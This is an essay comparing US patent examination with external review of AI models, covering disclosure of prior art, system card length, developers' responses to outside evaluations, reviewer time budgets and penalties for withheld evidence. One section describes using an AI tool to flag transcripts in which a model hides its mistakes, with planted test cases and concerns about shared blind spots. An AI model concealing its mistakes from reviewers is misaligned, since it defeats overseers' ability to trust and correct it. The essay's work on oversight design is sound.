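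Lemley agreed that comparing the quality of the documents would be ideal, but said there was no way to do so empirically. Court challenges offer a partial test. Curry cites older research in which challenges to a patent were much less likely to succeed if the applicant had cited the key documents during the examination. Examiners may have dealt with those documents properly. But courts also presume that a patent is valid, and judges and juries may be reluctant to second-guess an examiner they assume has read everything the applicant listed, so an applicant could gain protection by listing documents on a form even if the examiner never read them.

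According to an article in ACC Docket, 2016 research by Kuhn, Younge and Marco, based on internal patent office data, found that misleading data had led earlier scholars to severely overestimate how strongly examiners prefer their own searches. The researchers concluded that applicants' references play a crucial role in supporting rejections. The article doesn't say how large the error was, and it may be biased toward this conclusion because it promotes technology for managing lists of applicants' references. Still, an overestimate is plausible, because some references marked as the examiner's came from the applicant first.

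Even Budens accepted that examiners trust their own searches more, explaining that the office holds them responsible for all prior art, whoever finds it. Examiners probably rely heavily on their own results, but by a smaller margin than the 2 and 40 percent figures suggest. Nobody has shown that they would make better decisions if they relied more on the prior art applicants submit.

Reviewers of AI safety reports can't make the same choice. They often have to use what the developer submits, so they have more reason to worry about how the developer selected it.

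### Lists too long to read

The duty to disclose was supposed to make examiners' work easier. Curry recounts that in 1963 the patent office proposed requiring applicants to cite the significantly pertinent publications they knew of, partly because examiners had so much prior art to search. After objections, the office only advised applicants to do this. Disclosure became mandatory in 1977, and some applicants eventually submitted far more than anyone could read.

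Applicants over-disclose because they fear being accused later of hiding something. Borella and Rich (2024) explain that adding one more document costs far less than even being accused of inequitable conduct. Applicants also don't have to say which documents matter. Curry gives the example of an electronics company with thousands of patents, which has to draw attention to every one that is remotely relevant without submitting so many that a court suspects it of hiding the important ones. The office's 1986 manual suggested that deliberately burying a material document could itself be inequitable conduct. But an accuser would probably have to prove that the applicant knew the document was material and buried it among less important ones, which is much harder than pointing to a missing document.

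Most of the trouble comes from the small number of patents that cite more than 100 documents. Examiners told Kuhn and colleagues that reviewing so many is extremely difficult in the time available. National Law Review reports that the patent office gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year for large submissions, and Sterne Kessler's *New Information Disclosure Statement Fees Apply to Reexamination and Reissue* puts the office's annual cost at $10 million. The office received 527,000 applications in fiscal 2024, and 13 percent of applications list more than 50 items. If the extra hours were split equally among that 13 percent, each application would get a little over an hour, or about 20 extra seconds per document for an examiner with 200 to read.

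Few of the listed documents play any visible part in the examination. *A dataset of scientific citations in U.S. patent Office Actions* (Higham, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared the scientific works listed on the front pages of 50 randomly chosen patents with those cited in the examiners' letters. The front pages listed an average of 16.38 works, and the letters cited an average of 2.26. The medians were 5 and 1, so a few very long lists account for much of that difference. For 16 of the 50 patents, the front page left out at least one scientific work that the examiner had cited in a letter.

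Kuhn (2010), in *Information Overload at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, treats disclosure as a problem of searching for documents that might matter and then filtering them for the few that do. More disclosure helps with the search but makes the filtering harder. Kuhn argues that applicants' submissions are very likely to contain material documents, but that overloaded examiners often fail to use them.

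Suppose only one document would defeat a patent application, and the examiner has time to read 30 closely.

| | Selected list | Complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Documents listed | 15 | 300 |
| Chance that the list contains the damaging document | 80% | 99% |
| Chance that the examiner reads it, if it is listed | 100% | 10% |
| **Chance that the examiner reads it** | **80%** | **about 10%** |

The complete list is more honest but much less useful. The example exaggerates the difference in usefulness because it assumes the examiner picks documents at random, whereas a real examiner can look at titles and search the text. It also assumes the applicant who selects 15 documents does so in good faith. A dishonest applicant could leave out the one that matters, so it is hard to tell applicants to send less.

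Kuhn proposed redefining what applicants must disclose, with few changes to the office's rules and modest changes to case law. Curry would go further and abolish the duty to disclose prior art, since the European Patent Office operates without a comparable duty. Abolition would be a poor model for AI developers, because their most important evidence is private.

### Charging for long lists

In January 2025, the patent office began charging applicants who submit large numbers of references. The fee rises in tiers, and an applicant who moves up a tier subtracts what it has already paid, according to the law firm Finnegan. Small businesses get no discount.

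ACC Docket's older cost estimates help show whether the fees are large enough to matter. Its example company, with ten related applications and 200 references, would have spent up to $17,500 a year on copying or about $24,000 on selecting. The new fee would add $500 to each of the ten applications, raising the cost of copying to as much as $22,500. That is still slightly less than the cost of selecting, assuming the selected lists are short enough to avoid the fee. The fee might therefore change the decision for some families of patents, but it would matter little to a company with a valuable drug.

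Applicants must submit each disclosure form with a written statement of whether a fee is due, and Finnegan warns that the patent office probably won't consider a form without one. USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS)* adds that a general authorization to charge the applicant's account is not enough. An applicant could therefore submit a damaging document in good faith, but the examiner might not consider it because the fee statement is missing.

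Applicants did submit far fewer references over the following 16 months, as Crouch reported. A researcher could check whether examiners now use a larger share of them by repeating the count of documents used in rejections. Suppose applicants submitted 100 documents before the fee and examiners used two, and applicants now submit 40. If examiners still use two, the rate has risen to 5 percent, and applicants have dropped only documents that examiners would not have used. If examiners use 0.8 on average, the rate is still 2 percent, and applicants have dropped useful documents along with useless ones. The letters that Higham and colleagues compiled make this count easier than it was for Cotropia and colleagues, and they also cover abandoned applications, which the earlier sample left out.

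### Whether long system cards cause the same problem

Readers could miss a bad result in a long system card in the same way, but this is a conjecture by analogy with patents. Suppose the developer of our hypothetical filter for biological weapons requests reports that 300 of 1,000 dangerous requests written in a rarely spoken language got through, but puts this on page 180 of a 200-page card, after dozens of reassuring results. If anyone later complains, the developer can say it disclosed the failure, but a customer with an afternoon to choose between three models may never see it.

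*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, about seven per card. Developers had run 68 percent of them internally, so a typical card would cite about two from outsiders. Seven evaluations are not too many to read about, but these counts don't measure length, and a single evaluation can take up many pages. A reader who wants independent evidence still has to separate it from the developer's own.

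The problem may be milder than with patents. A developer faces no general penalty for leaving things out, so it has less reason to include everything. Developers also explain their results in system cards, whereas a patent applicant can submit a bare list of titles. Readers can search a card or have a model summarize it, although the model might miss the same unfavorable paragraph that a tired reader would.

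Unlike patent examiners, who are paid to consider the references an applicant lists, most readers of a system card have no duty to read any of it. Researchers could test whether a card's length makes serious problems harder to find. They could give one group a 20-page version and another the full 200 pages, allow both an hour, and ask them to name the model's three most serious known weaknesses. If the group with the full card did worse, developers could put the worst results at the beginning and keep the long version for specialists.

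### What developers do with outside findings

Evidence also flows the other way, from outsiders to the developer. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues at Harvard asked whether AI companies act on it. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings down:

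| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a qualifying company response | 25 |
| Of those, findings without one | 154 |

86 percent of the significant findings had no qualifying response. The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge what might be a hazard, which makes the result harder for the companies to dismiss.

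The result depends heavily on what counts as a response. It had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and it had to be proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the outside work. Suppose a university laboratory, instead of the developer's engineer, had discovered the 300 failures in the filter. The definition would sort the company's possible reactions like this:

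| The company's reaction | Qualifying response? |
|---|---|
| It retrains the filter on that language and credits the laboratory in a public update | Yes |
| It retrains the filter and tells nobody | No |
| It announces a better filter without mentioning the laboratory | No |
| It thanks the laboratory and says that it takes safety seriously | No |
| It shows publicly that the laboratory's test was faulty | No, because there is no mitigation |

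The second and third companies fixed the problem, and the fifth may have had nothing to fix. The count groups all three with the fourth, which did nothing. This is a sensible way to measure public accountability, but it can't show how often the companies made their models safer. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent. The evidence is compatible with the original 14 percent and with nearly any higher figure.

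Developers have ordinary reasons to say nothing. If a developer announces that a filter was weak, attackers can look for customers still using the old version. Engineers may not know which of several outside reports prompted a change. A company's lawyers may not want to admit that a product was unsafe. Developers also had at most a few months to respond to findings published in the summer of 2026 before the study came out in November.

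The 179 findings are also pooled. One report can contain several findings, and outsiders test some developers much more than others, so a single company that never credits anyone could raise the figure substantially.

Evaluators could remove some of the uncertainty by repeating their tests. The laboratory could send its 1,000 requests again six months later. If 300 still got through, the company would not have fixed the problem, whatever it had said. A drop to 30 would show that something had improved, although the laboratory couldn't tell whether its report was the reason. Retesting works only for problems that show up in a product outsiders can use, so it would not reveal whether a developer had started taking its internal alerts more seriously.

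A silent fix is still worse than an announced one because customers can't tell whether the version they are using has the fault, other developers don't learn to look for it in their own models, and the laboratory doesn't know whether to keep looking. Patent examination avoids these problems because the applicant has to answer the examiner, and the answer goes into the file. The applicant may argue that the examiner is wrong, but that reply would not count under the Belfer Center researchers' definition.

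Governments used outside findings somewhat more visibly than companies did, though still not much. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that formal arrangements for response, verification and follow-up could make companies react more consistently.

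Requiring developers to answer only outside findings as serious as the 179 would not have burdened them much. The whole industry would have had to give about four answers a month over those 42 months. Developers could reasonably object that a duty to answer every outside report would waste their time, since anyone can publish a bad test and a popular model may have hundreds of critics, while a patent applicant has one examiner to satisfy.

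## How much time reviewers have

An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on a US patent application, according to Frakes and Wasserman in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Those hours cover reading the application, searching for prior art, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's attorney. In the carmaker's case, rejecting the heated-wheel claim required two articles and a reason for combining them. An examiner who found only the convertible before time ran out would have had to allow the claim, because the law favors the applicant unless the examiner can explain a refusal.

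Most reviewers of AI models work under a similar default. If they run out of time, the developer can release the model anyway. The patent office has made millions of decisions under similar time pressure, and researchers have used them to estimate what happens when reviewers get less time.

### Hours and credits

The USPTO manages examiners' time through credits called "counts". An examiner earns up to two per application. For many years, one came with the first office action and the other when the examiner allowed the application or the applicant gave up. Since 2010, examiners have also earned partial credits for final rejections and for interviews they initiate. The office sets the number of hours in which an examiner should earn two credits, and strongly encourages examiners to meet their quota every two weeks.

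The hours allotted per application depend on the technology and the examiner's federal pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15 percent, presumably because the office expects experienced examiners to work faster. For compound tools, which combine several tools in one, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 gets 19.7 hours per application, which falls to 10.2 by GS-14. In two 40-hour weeks spent entirely on examination, the quota would rise from about four applications to about eight.

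When Frakes and Wasserman published their study, most of these allotments had hardly changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours per application in 2010. A consulting firm that reviewed the schedule that year reported that examiners consistently wanted more time. One examiner said there was "not enough time to do a proper job".

The credits also make it easier to approve than to refuse. An examiner who allows an application gets the closing credit immediately and has to write almost no justification. An examiner who rejects it has to explain why and wait for the applicant to respond or give up. An extra day of searching earns no credit.

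On a fixed budget, the office can't give all examiners more time per application without finishing fewer applications and lengthening the backlog. GAO's figures for fiscal 2024 work out to about 59 new applications per examiner, or more than one a week, not counting those left over from earlier years.

### Why experienced examiners approve more

Lemley and Sampat's *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012) found that experienced examiners appeared to screen applications less strictly than new ones. It used the January 2001 applications from their earlier work and compared examiners within the same technical group. Examiners with at least eight years' experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than those in their first two years. On the patents they granted, the experienced examiners cited 1.7 fewer earlier patents and were 13 percentage points more likely to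 have granted the patent without first rejecting it.

Lemley and Sampat found little sign that experienced examiners received better applications. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, and experienced examiners' applications were about as long as everyone else's.

Examiners who left by the end of 2006 had granted applications at almost the same rate as equally experienced colleagues who stayed. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that strict examiners tend to quit and leave the lenient ones behind. The evidence is weaker for the veterans, because many of the people hired alongside them had already left before 2001.

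Learning could also explain the pattern. A skilled examiner might cite only the documents that matter and quickly steer the applicant toward a claim that deserves a patent. But such negotiation can't explain the patents that veterans granted without any rejection. The European results also count against the learning explanation. When the European Patent Office had granted a patent on the same invention, the US examiner's experience made no significant difference. When it had rejected the application, the most experienced US examiners were 12 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than the newest ones. Lemley and Sampat don't treat European decisions as a gold standard, but the veterans' extra approvals look suspicious because they were concentrated among applications that another office had refused.

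The data could not show whether shorter hours were responsible, because they lacked the examiners' pay grades and covered each examiner at only one point in time.

### The same examiners before and after promotion

Frakes and Wasserman got the examiners' grades through freedom of information requests and matched about 9,000 examiners to more than a million applications decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions, which removes the effect of permanent differences in strictness between examiners.

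| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, with some power to sign decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
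| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The average grant rate was 68 percent, so even the smaller estimate of 10.3 percentage points is a large effect for a change unrelated to the inventions. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner.

Examiners also seemed to do less work on each application. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of their rejections that were for obviousness fell by 5 points; the overall average was 45 percent. These rejections usually take the longest, because the examiner often has to combine several documents. The examiner's share of the citations also fell by 5 points, or by 2 after separating out the effect of experience. That share is a poor guide to whether one applicant was honest, but it is more useful here because supervisors assign applications nearly at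 random, so applicants' citation lists should be about as long after a promotion as before it. The measure still covers only issued patents, and a promotion changes which applications become patents.

The extra patents were probably weaker than average. Among US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, those granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to have been granted in both. This does not prove the extra patents were invalid, because foreign offices also make mistakes and inventors who apply in all three places are not typical.

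The most serious rival explanation is weaker oversight. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign some or all of their decisions without a superior's approval, so careless work was less likely to be caught. Grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which carried no such power, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. Frakes and Wasserman reply that careless examiners would have no special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. This isn't very convincing, because someone avoiding work might well cut the most laborious part first.

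The timing of the changes is better evidence. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again among examiners who stayed in the same grade. Among examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more, the grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived. Weaker oversight would explain this pattern only if supervisors relaxed suddenly at each promotion and then gradually became stricter. More plausibly, examiners struggled with having less time per application and slowly learned to cope. Pay raises within a grade, which don't cut the time per application, did not have the same effect.

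Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether promoted examiners received different kinds of applications. The share that applicants had already filed abroad did not change meaningfully, and the share from large companies was nearly flat from GS-11 onward. The study is weakest on the early promotions. Most examiners pass through the lowest grades within a year, so only the unusual ones who stayed longer help separate the effect of review time from that of experience.

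These results largely explain what Lemley and Sampat saw. In a later review of the research, Frakes and Wasserman attribute most of the veterans' leniency to having less time per application and to the year the office hired them. Examiners who joined in the 1990s, when the office's leaders encouraged granting, kept higher grant rates throughout their careers. Experience by itself first raised grant rates and later lowered them. An AI testing body might similarly find that if its first recruits learn their habits under pressure to approve, they keep those habits after the pressure ends.

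### Examiners and their next employers

Examiners' careers can also affect their decisions. Many leave for law firms that represent patent applicants, which pay much more. Before leaving, they decide applications filed by firms they might like to join, and each letter they send shows both the firm's name and their own.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million patent decisions to the examiners' later jobs. In their 2024 revision, they estimate that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 of 100 from a future employer. The patents granted to these firms also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a rough sign of lower quality.

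An examiner might have liked the firm's work, and the firm might have hired the examiner for reasons unrelated to the decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested these explanations by looking at other firms the examiner could have hoped to join. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. Unlike examiners who stayed at the office, those who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. These results are hard to explain unless examiners had some concern for future jobs, although there need not have been any explicit deal.

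Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that the office should restrict where examiners work next. Such a rule could put off talented recruits, and examiners may work harder in the hope of a better job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) points out that the effect also varies between agencies. Earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find it.

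AI reviewers could face a stronger temptation, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a tester can easily guess who might offer them their next job. But a developer may want to hire the tester who found the most faults. A testing body could check for favoritism by comparing what its staff found with where they later worked, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did, but this would require data on far more decisions than any AI reviewer has made so far.

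### The case for checking lightly

Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that longer reviews to prevent bad patents would probably waste money because very few patents matter. By his estimate, at most about 2 percent end up in a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2 percent go to trial. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the fees that keep them in force.

Some patents earn royalties without a lawsuit. Lemley guessed that owners either sue over or license about 5 percent of patents, and said it troubled him that such an important number was only an estimate. Some academics thought it was too low, and some patent attorneys thought it was too high.

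When a patent does matter, lawyers and experts may spend hundreds or thousands of hours assessing whether it is valid. Lemley thought it cheaper for society to do this for the few important patents than to pay examiners to study all the others more closely. Courts invalidated 46 percent of the patents whose validity they finally decided, which shows that examiners make serious mistakes and that courts can correct them. Those patents were not a random sample, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all patents are invalid.

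Lemley had to guess how much the extra time would help. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced several of his guesses with estimates based on examiners' promotions.

| If examiners had twice as long | Lemley assumed | Frakes and Wasserman estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
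| Applicants' legal fees during examination | Twice as high | Possibly $301 million a year lower |

They put the cost of doubling examiners' time at $660 million a year. Against that, they counted $491 million in avoided litigation, $112 million in avoided challenges before the patent office's own judges, and the $301 million in legal fees. The total is $904 million, so they concluded that the office should consider spending more.

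The benefits exceed the cost only if they include savings in legal fees. Without those savings, the benefits come to $603 million, $57 million less than the cost. Frakes and Wasserman expect applicants to save because examiners with more time would need 0.56 fewer rounds of letters per application. That is plausible if rushed examiners write poor rejections that they later have to replace, but a thorough examiner might also raise more objections. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors review new research, questions this assumption and asks whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality.

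The other estimates are uncertain too. Frakes and Wasserman's lower scenario for litigation savings is $332 million before discounting future savings, compared with $572 million in their main scenario. If that figure is right and the discount rate is 7 percent a year instead of 3, total savings come to about $634 million, slightly less than the cost, even with the lower legal fees.

However, the calculation omits the main concern about invalid patents, that they can raise prices and block later inventions. Counting even a modest value for those harms would again favor longer reviews. Frakes and Wasserman therefore have the stronger argument, though by a smaller margin than $904 million against $660 million suggests. When they presented the work to congressional staff, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) called their conclusions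 about examiners' time "seemingly innocuous", but objected that talk of "bad patents" had badly damaged the US patent system.

### When one mistake can be very expensive

The disagreement comes down to a simple comparison. Extra scrutiny is worth buying if

cost of preventing one wrong approval < average harm from a wrong approval

Jotwell reports that doubling examiners' time would lead to about 80,000 fewer patents a year. This would cost the office $660 million, or about $8,300 for each patent it avoided granting. Lemley argues that most of those patents would never have hurt anyone. But the extra scrutiny can be worth the money even if nearly all of them are harmless. If 99 wrongly granted patents do no damage and the hundredth costs society $1 million, the average harm is $10,000 per patent, more than the $8,300 the office would spend to avoid granting each one.

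Rare disasters matter far more for AI than for patents. California's law on frontier models treats $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. The table shows the average harm from a wrongly approved model, assuming it causes either exactly that much damage or none.

| Wrongly approved models that cause $1 billion in damage | Average harm per wrong approval |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 million |
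| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |

Even in the last row, it would be worth spending 12 times what the patent office would spend to prevent a wrong approval. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and reviewers can't find out by waiting for a long record of disasters, as patent researchers could with lawsuits. The table leaves out deaths, which for many people would be the main concern.

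Lemley's argument also depends on courts correcting mistakes later. A judge can cancel a bad patent, and a company that paid too much can sometimes recover its money. A court can award damages after an AI disaster, but it can't undo deaths or recall a model people have already downloaded.

But part of Lemley's reasoning, that effort should go to the few cases that matter, supports closer review of AI, because those cases are easier to pick out in AI than in patents. An examiner can rarely tell which of 100 applications will end up in court, but a regulator can use computing power and test results to identify the most capable models before release, and give thousands of smaller models only a quick check. Because this sorting would miss a small model with an unexpected dangerous ability, the quick check would still have to look for such abilities.

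Longer reviews also have drawbacks that the comparison leaves out. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that an extra year's delay in granting patents could cost the world economy close to $12 billion. Delaying a useful AI model also hurts people, such as programmers who could have used it to fix security flaws. The harm from wrongly blocking a safe model never appears in incident reports.

### Reviewer-days for AI models

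Measuring time in reviewer-days (one person working for eight hours) makes it easier to compare AI reviews with patent examinations. These estimates use the reviews for which the numbers of people and days are public.

| Review | People | Time | Reviewer-days (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US patent application | 1 | 19 hours | 2.4 |
| METR's test of part of Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
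| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days on site | Up to 18, plus work elsewhere |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, per month | 6 | About 21 working days | Up to 126 |

None of these AI reviews covered a single release from beginning to end. It is realistic to assume that a company releases one major model a month, since OpenAI alone made four releases from June to September 2026. At that pace, a six-person team like METR's would have at most 126 reviewer-days per release, even if its members worked on nothing else. The true figure for METR's team is probably well below that, because its members also have to write reports and study risks that aren't specific to one model.

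That is still about 50 times as long as a patent examiner gets, but there is much more to read. One person would need about 146 working days to spend a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from a single incident, the Hugging Face breach. That is more working time than the whole team has in its month.

Total staff numbers are a poor guide to how thoroughly government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office test models, because many employees do research, write guidance or negotiate with companies. Suppose an institute has 40 testers who each work 220 days a year, spend half of that time testing new models, and review 20 models annually. That would allow 220 reviewer-days per model. But if a developer provides access ten working days before launch, and only eight people can usefully work on one model at once,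 the model gets 80. Hiring another 40 testers would not change that number, but another ten days of access would double it.

The number of calendar days also matters because some tests must be done in order. A tester may need several days to find a weakness in a filter, several more to work out how far it extends, and another week to check the developer's fix. Developers also tend to release models at around the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on September 22, so an institute testing both would have had to divide its staff.

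Patent examiners don't face a launch deadline, since no patent issues until they finish. A shortage of examiners causes both rushed approvals and a backlog. Where AI reviewers have no power over a release, a shortage of reviewers just means less checking. A law could give them a minimum number of days with each frontier model before launch. Developers would then have a reason to provide access early, and reviewers who ran out of time could at least say which tests they had not finished.

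### How much time AI tools could save

AI tools could do some of the reading. The patent office recently tried out an AI search that lists up to ten documents. It should save the most time when the decisive article is on the list. It could waste time, or do worse harm, if examiners treat a list without that article as proof that no such article exists.

AI reviewers already depend on such tools. AI agents made mistakes while analyzing data for the investigators at OpenAI, which is a reason for caution but doesn't establish an error rate. To decide how far to trust a tool, a reviewer needs to know how often it misses real problems and how often it raises false alarms.

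Suppose a developer hands over 10,000 transcripts, of which 20 show a model hiding its mistakes. An AI tool flags 90 percent of the bad transcripts and 2 percent of the harmless ones. A reviewer needs ten minutes to read each transcript.

| | People read everything | People read what the tool flags |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts read by people | 10,000 | About 218 |
| Time needed | 1,667 hours | 36 hours |
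| Bad transcripts that people see | 20 | 18 |

This is a very good use of the reviewer's time if the 90 percent figure is right, even though more than nine in ten of the flagged transcripts are harmless. But the reviewer doesn't know in advance that there are 20 bad transcripts, and checking a sample of the unflagged ones gives limited reassurance. If reviewers read 300 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of the unflagged transcripts are bad, which could still mean nearly 100 bad ones.

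A better test is for the reviewer to hide 50 transcripts with realistic problems among the others and count how many the tool flags. This measures how well the tool finds problems like the planted ones, though it could still miss a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. Using a tool from a different developer would also help, because a model from the same developer might share blind spots with the one under review, a risk that OpenAI took in its investigation.

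Managers will be tempted to turn faster tools into larger quotas. The patent office did something similar when it gave examiners less time for each application as they were promoted, and grant rates rose. An institute that adopts an AI tool could avoid repeating this by keeping the time testers have for each model the same for a year and measuring how many more problems they find before deciding how many more models each tester can review.

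## Penalties and rewards for candor

Reviewers who are short of time benefit most when the party under review volunteers unfavorable information. Whether an applicant or developer does so depends on what it would lose by disclosing the information and what it would lose if someone later found out it had withheld it. US patent law relies mainly on the fear of being found out to encourage disclosure.

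### How withheld documents come to light

The patent office doesn't investigate whether applicants have hidden prior art. An examiner who finds a missing document uses it to reject a claim, but doesn't ask why the applicant left it out. The question usually comes up years later, when the patent's owner sues a rival for infringement and the rival accuses the owner of inequitable conduct.

Only a lawsuit is likely to produce the evidence. Chisum (1997) explains in *Best Mode Concealment and Inequitable Conduct in Patent Procurement* that the accusation depends on what particular people knew and intended at particular times. That information isn't public, and it normally emerges because American courts let each side demand the other's internal documents. Chisum adds that the accusation appeals to rivals with weak technical arguments, who can "try the person rather than the patent". Even a rival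 with strong arguments may add it, hoping to recover its legal fees.

A successful accusation of deception about one claim makes the whole patent unenforceable, whereas ordinary challenges defeat a patent claim by claim. It can also endanger related patents and expose the owner to an antitrust suit.

But most owners never face that risk. Lemley estimates that at most about 2 percent of patents end up in a lawsuit. An owner with something to hide can also avoid suing, although a patent is worth much less to an owner who dares not enforce it.

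### The Therasense ruling

Courts first used this kind of penalty against outright fraud. In a 1944 Supreme Court case, a company's attorneys had written an article praising its invention, got a well-known expert to sign it, and submitted it to the patent office as evidence. Lower courts later extended the penalty to applicants who had only failed to disclose something, sometimes through negligence. They also used a sliding scale, on which strong evidence that a document mattered could make up for weak evidence of intent to deceive.

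The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ended this in 2011 in a dispute over a test strip for measuring blood sugar. Abbott had applied for the patent in 1984, and examiners had repeatedly rejected it over an earlier Abbott patent, which said that a sensor had a protective membrane "optionally, but preferably" when used on live blood. In 1997 Abbott argued that its new strip was different because it needed no membrane, and its research director swore that experts would have read the earlier patent as requiring one. A few years before, Abbott had told the European Patent Office that it was "unequivocally clear" that the membrane was optional. Abbott never showed the American examiner those filings.

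A trial judge found the patent unenforceable. The appeals court set that finding aside and told the judge to reconsider it under a stricter test, which Rader (2011), in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company*, set out for the majority. An accuser must now prove two things separately:

- **Intent.** The applicant knew of the information, knew it was material, and deliberately withheld it. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and deceit must be the single most reasonable explanation for it. If an innocent explanation is equally reasonable, the accusation fails.
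- **Materiality.** More likely than not, the office would have refused a claim if it had known. The accuser can skip this step if the applicant committed "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. Merely failing to disclose something doesn't qualify.

Patently-O's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company (Fed. Cir. 2011) (en banc)* (2011) describes a six-to-one-to-four split among the judges and notes that, even after finding inequitable conduct, a judge must weigh the equities before making the patent unenforceable.

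The majority argued that the old rules had encouraged lawyers to accuse one another on weak evidence and applicants to send examiners too many documents. Rader cited an estimate that 80 percent of infringement cases included an accusation of inequitable conduct. That figure is doubtful. A later count of patent cases, *The Exergen and Therasense Effects*, calls the two studies behind the court's claim of overuse "deeply flawed" and concludes that the court exaggerated the problem. Rantanen, in *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, also questions the claim and points out that courts very rarely found inequitable conduct. Rival companies could still have made the accusation often, and even an accusation that fails costs money to answer.

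The ruling seems to have made the accusation harder to prove without changing applicants' habits much. In 2016 Leydig told clients that a rival could still make the initial accusation fairly easily, and that applicants were still disclosing too much as a precaution. The fees that the office introduced in 2025 have probably done more than the ruling to shorten the lists applicants submit.

Accusers can still win. Managing IP's *Becton Dickinson succeeds under heightened inequitable conduct standard* reports that Becton Dickinson beat Abbott again when the trial judge applied the new test to the same European filings. But accusers now have difficulty winning without a full trial. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit overturned a judge's finding of inequitable conduct, made without a trial, in Global Tubing v. Tenaris, a dispute over steel tubing (Alston & Bird, *Patent Case Summaries March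 4, 2026*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *What US Patent Holders Need to Know About Inequitable Conduct Right Now*, the appeals court found genuine disputes over both the patent owner's intent and the importance of the withheld documents.

Nobody knows whether the stricter test has led more applicants to withhold prior art, but the history suggests that a very severe penalty can be self-defeating. Rader defended the stricter test partly by pointing to how harsh the penalty was. If a regulator could respond to a missing test result only by banning the model, courts might well demand a similarly strict standard of proof, and the regulator would seldom be able to impose the ban.

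### The experiments that Lindis left out

The patent case most similar to an omitted safety test concerns a cancer drug. The German company Lindis Biotech had two patents on giving patients a steroid with an antibody that directs the immune system against tumors. Such antibodies can set off a dangerous immune reaction, which steroids reduce. Doctors might expect the steroid to also stop the antibody from killing tumor cells, but the patents reported the "surprising finding" that it did not.

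That finding came from what witnesses called "quick and dirty" experiments in 2002. Horst Lindhofer, one of the inventors, then had scientists at another company, Trion, repeat the work to get more reliable data. Their report stated at least ten times that the steroid dexamethasone inhibited the killing of tumor cells. Lindhofer signed the report on April 12, 2005. Two weeks later, he filed the first patent application, using the results of the earlier experiments.

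Trion's data went to the European Medicines Agency, which repeated the conclusion in a public report in 2009. In February 2011, Lindhofer gave that report to the American patent office in support of an unrelated application. A month later, Lindis's side told the office that the surprising finding was a "key advantage" of the steroid invention. Lindis's side never submitted either report in the steroid application. In 2014, after the examiner had agreed to allow the claims, it sent a disclosure form listing 20 other documents.

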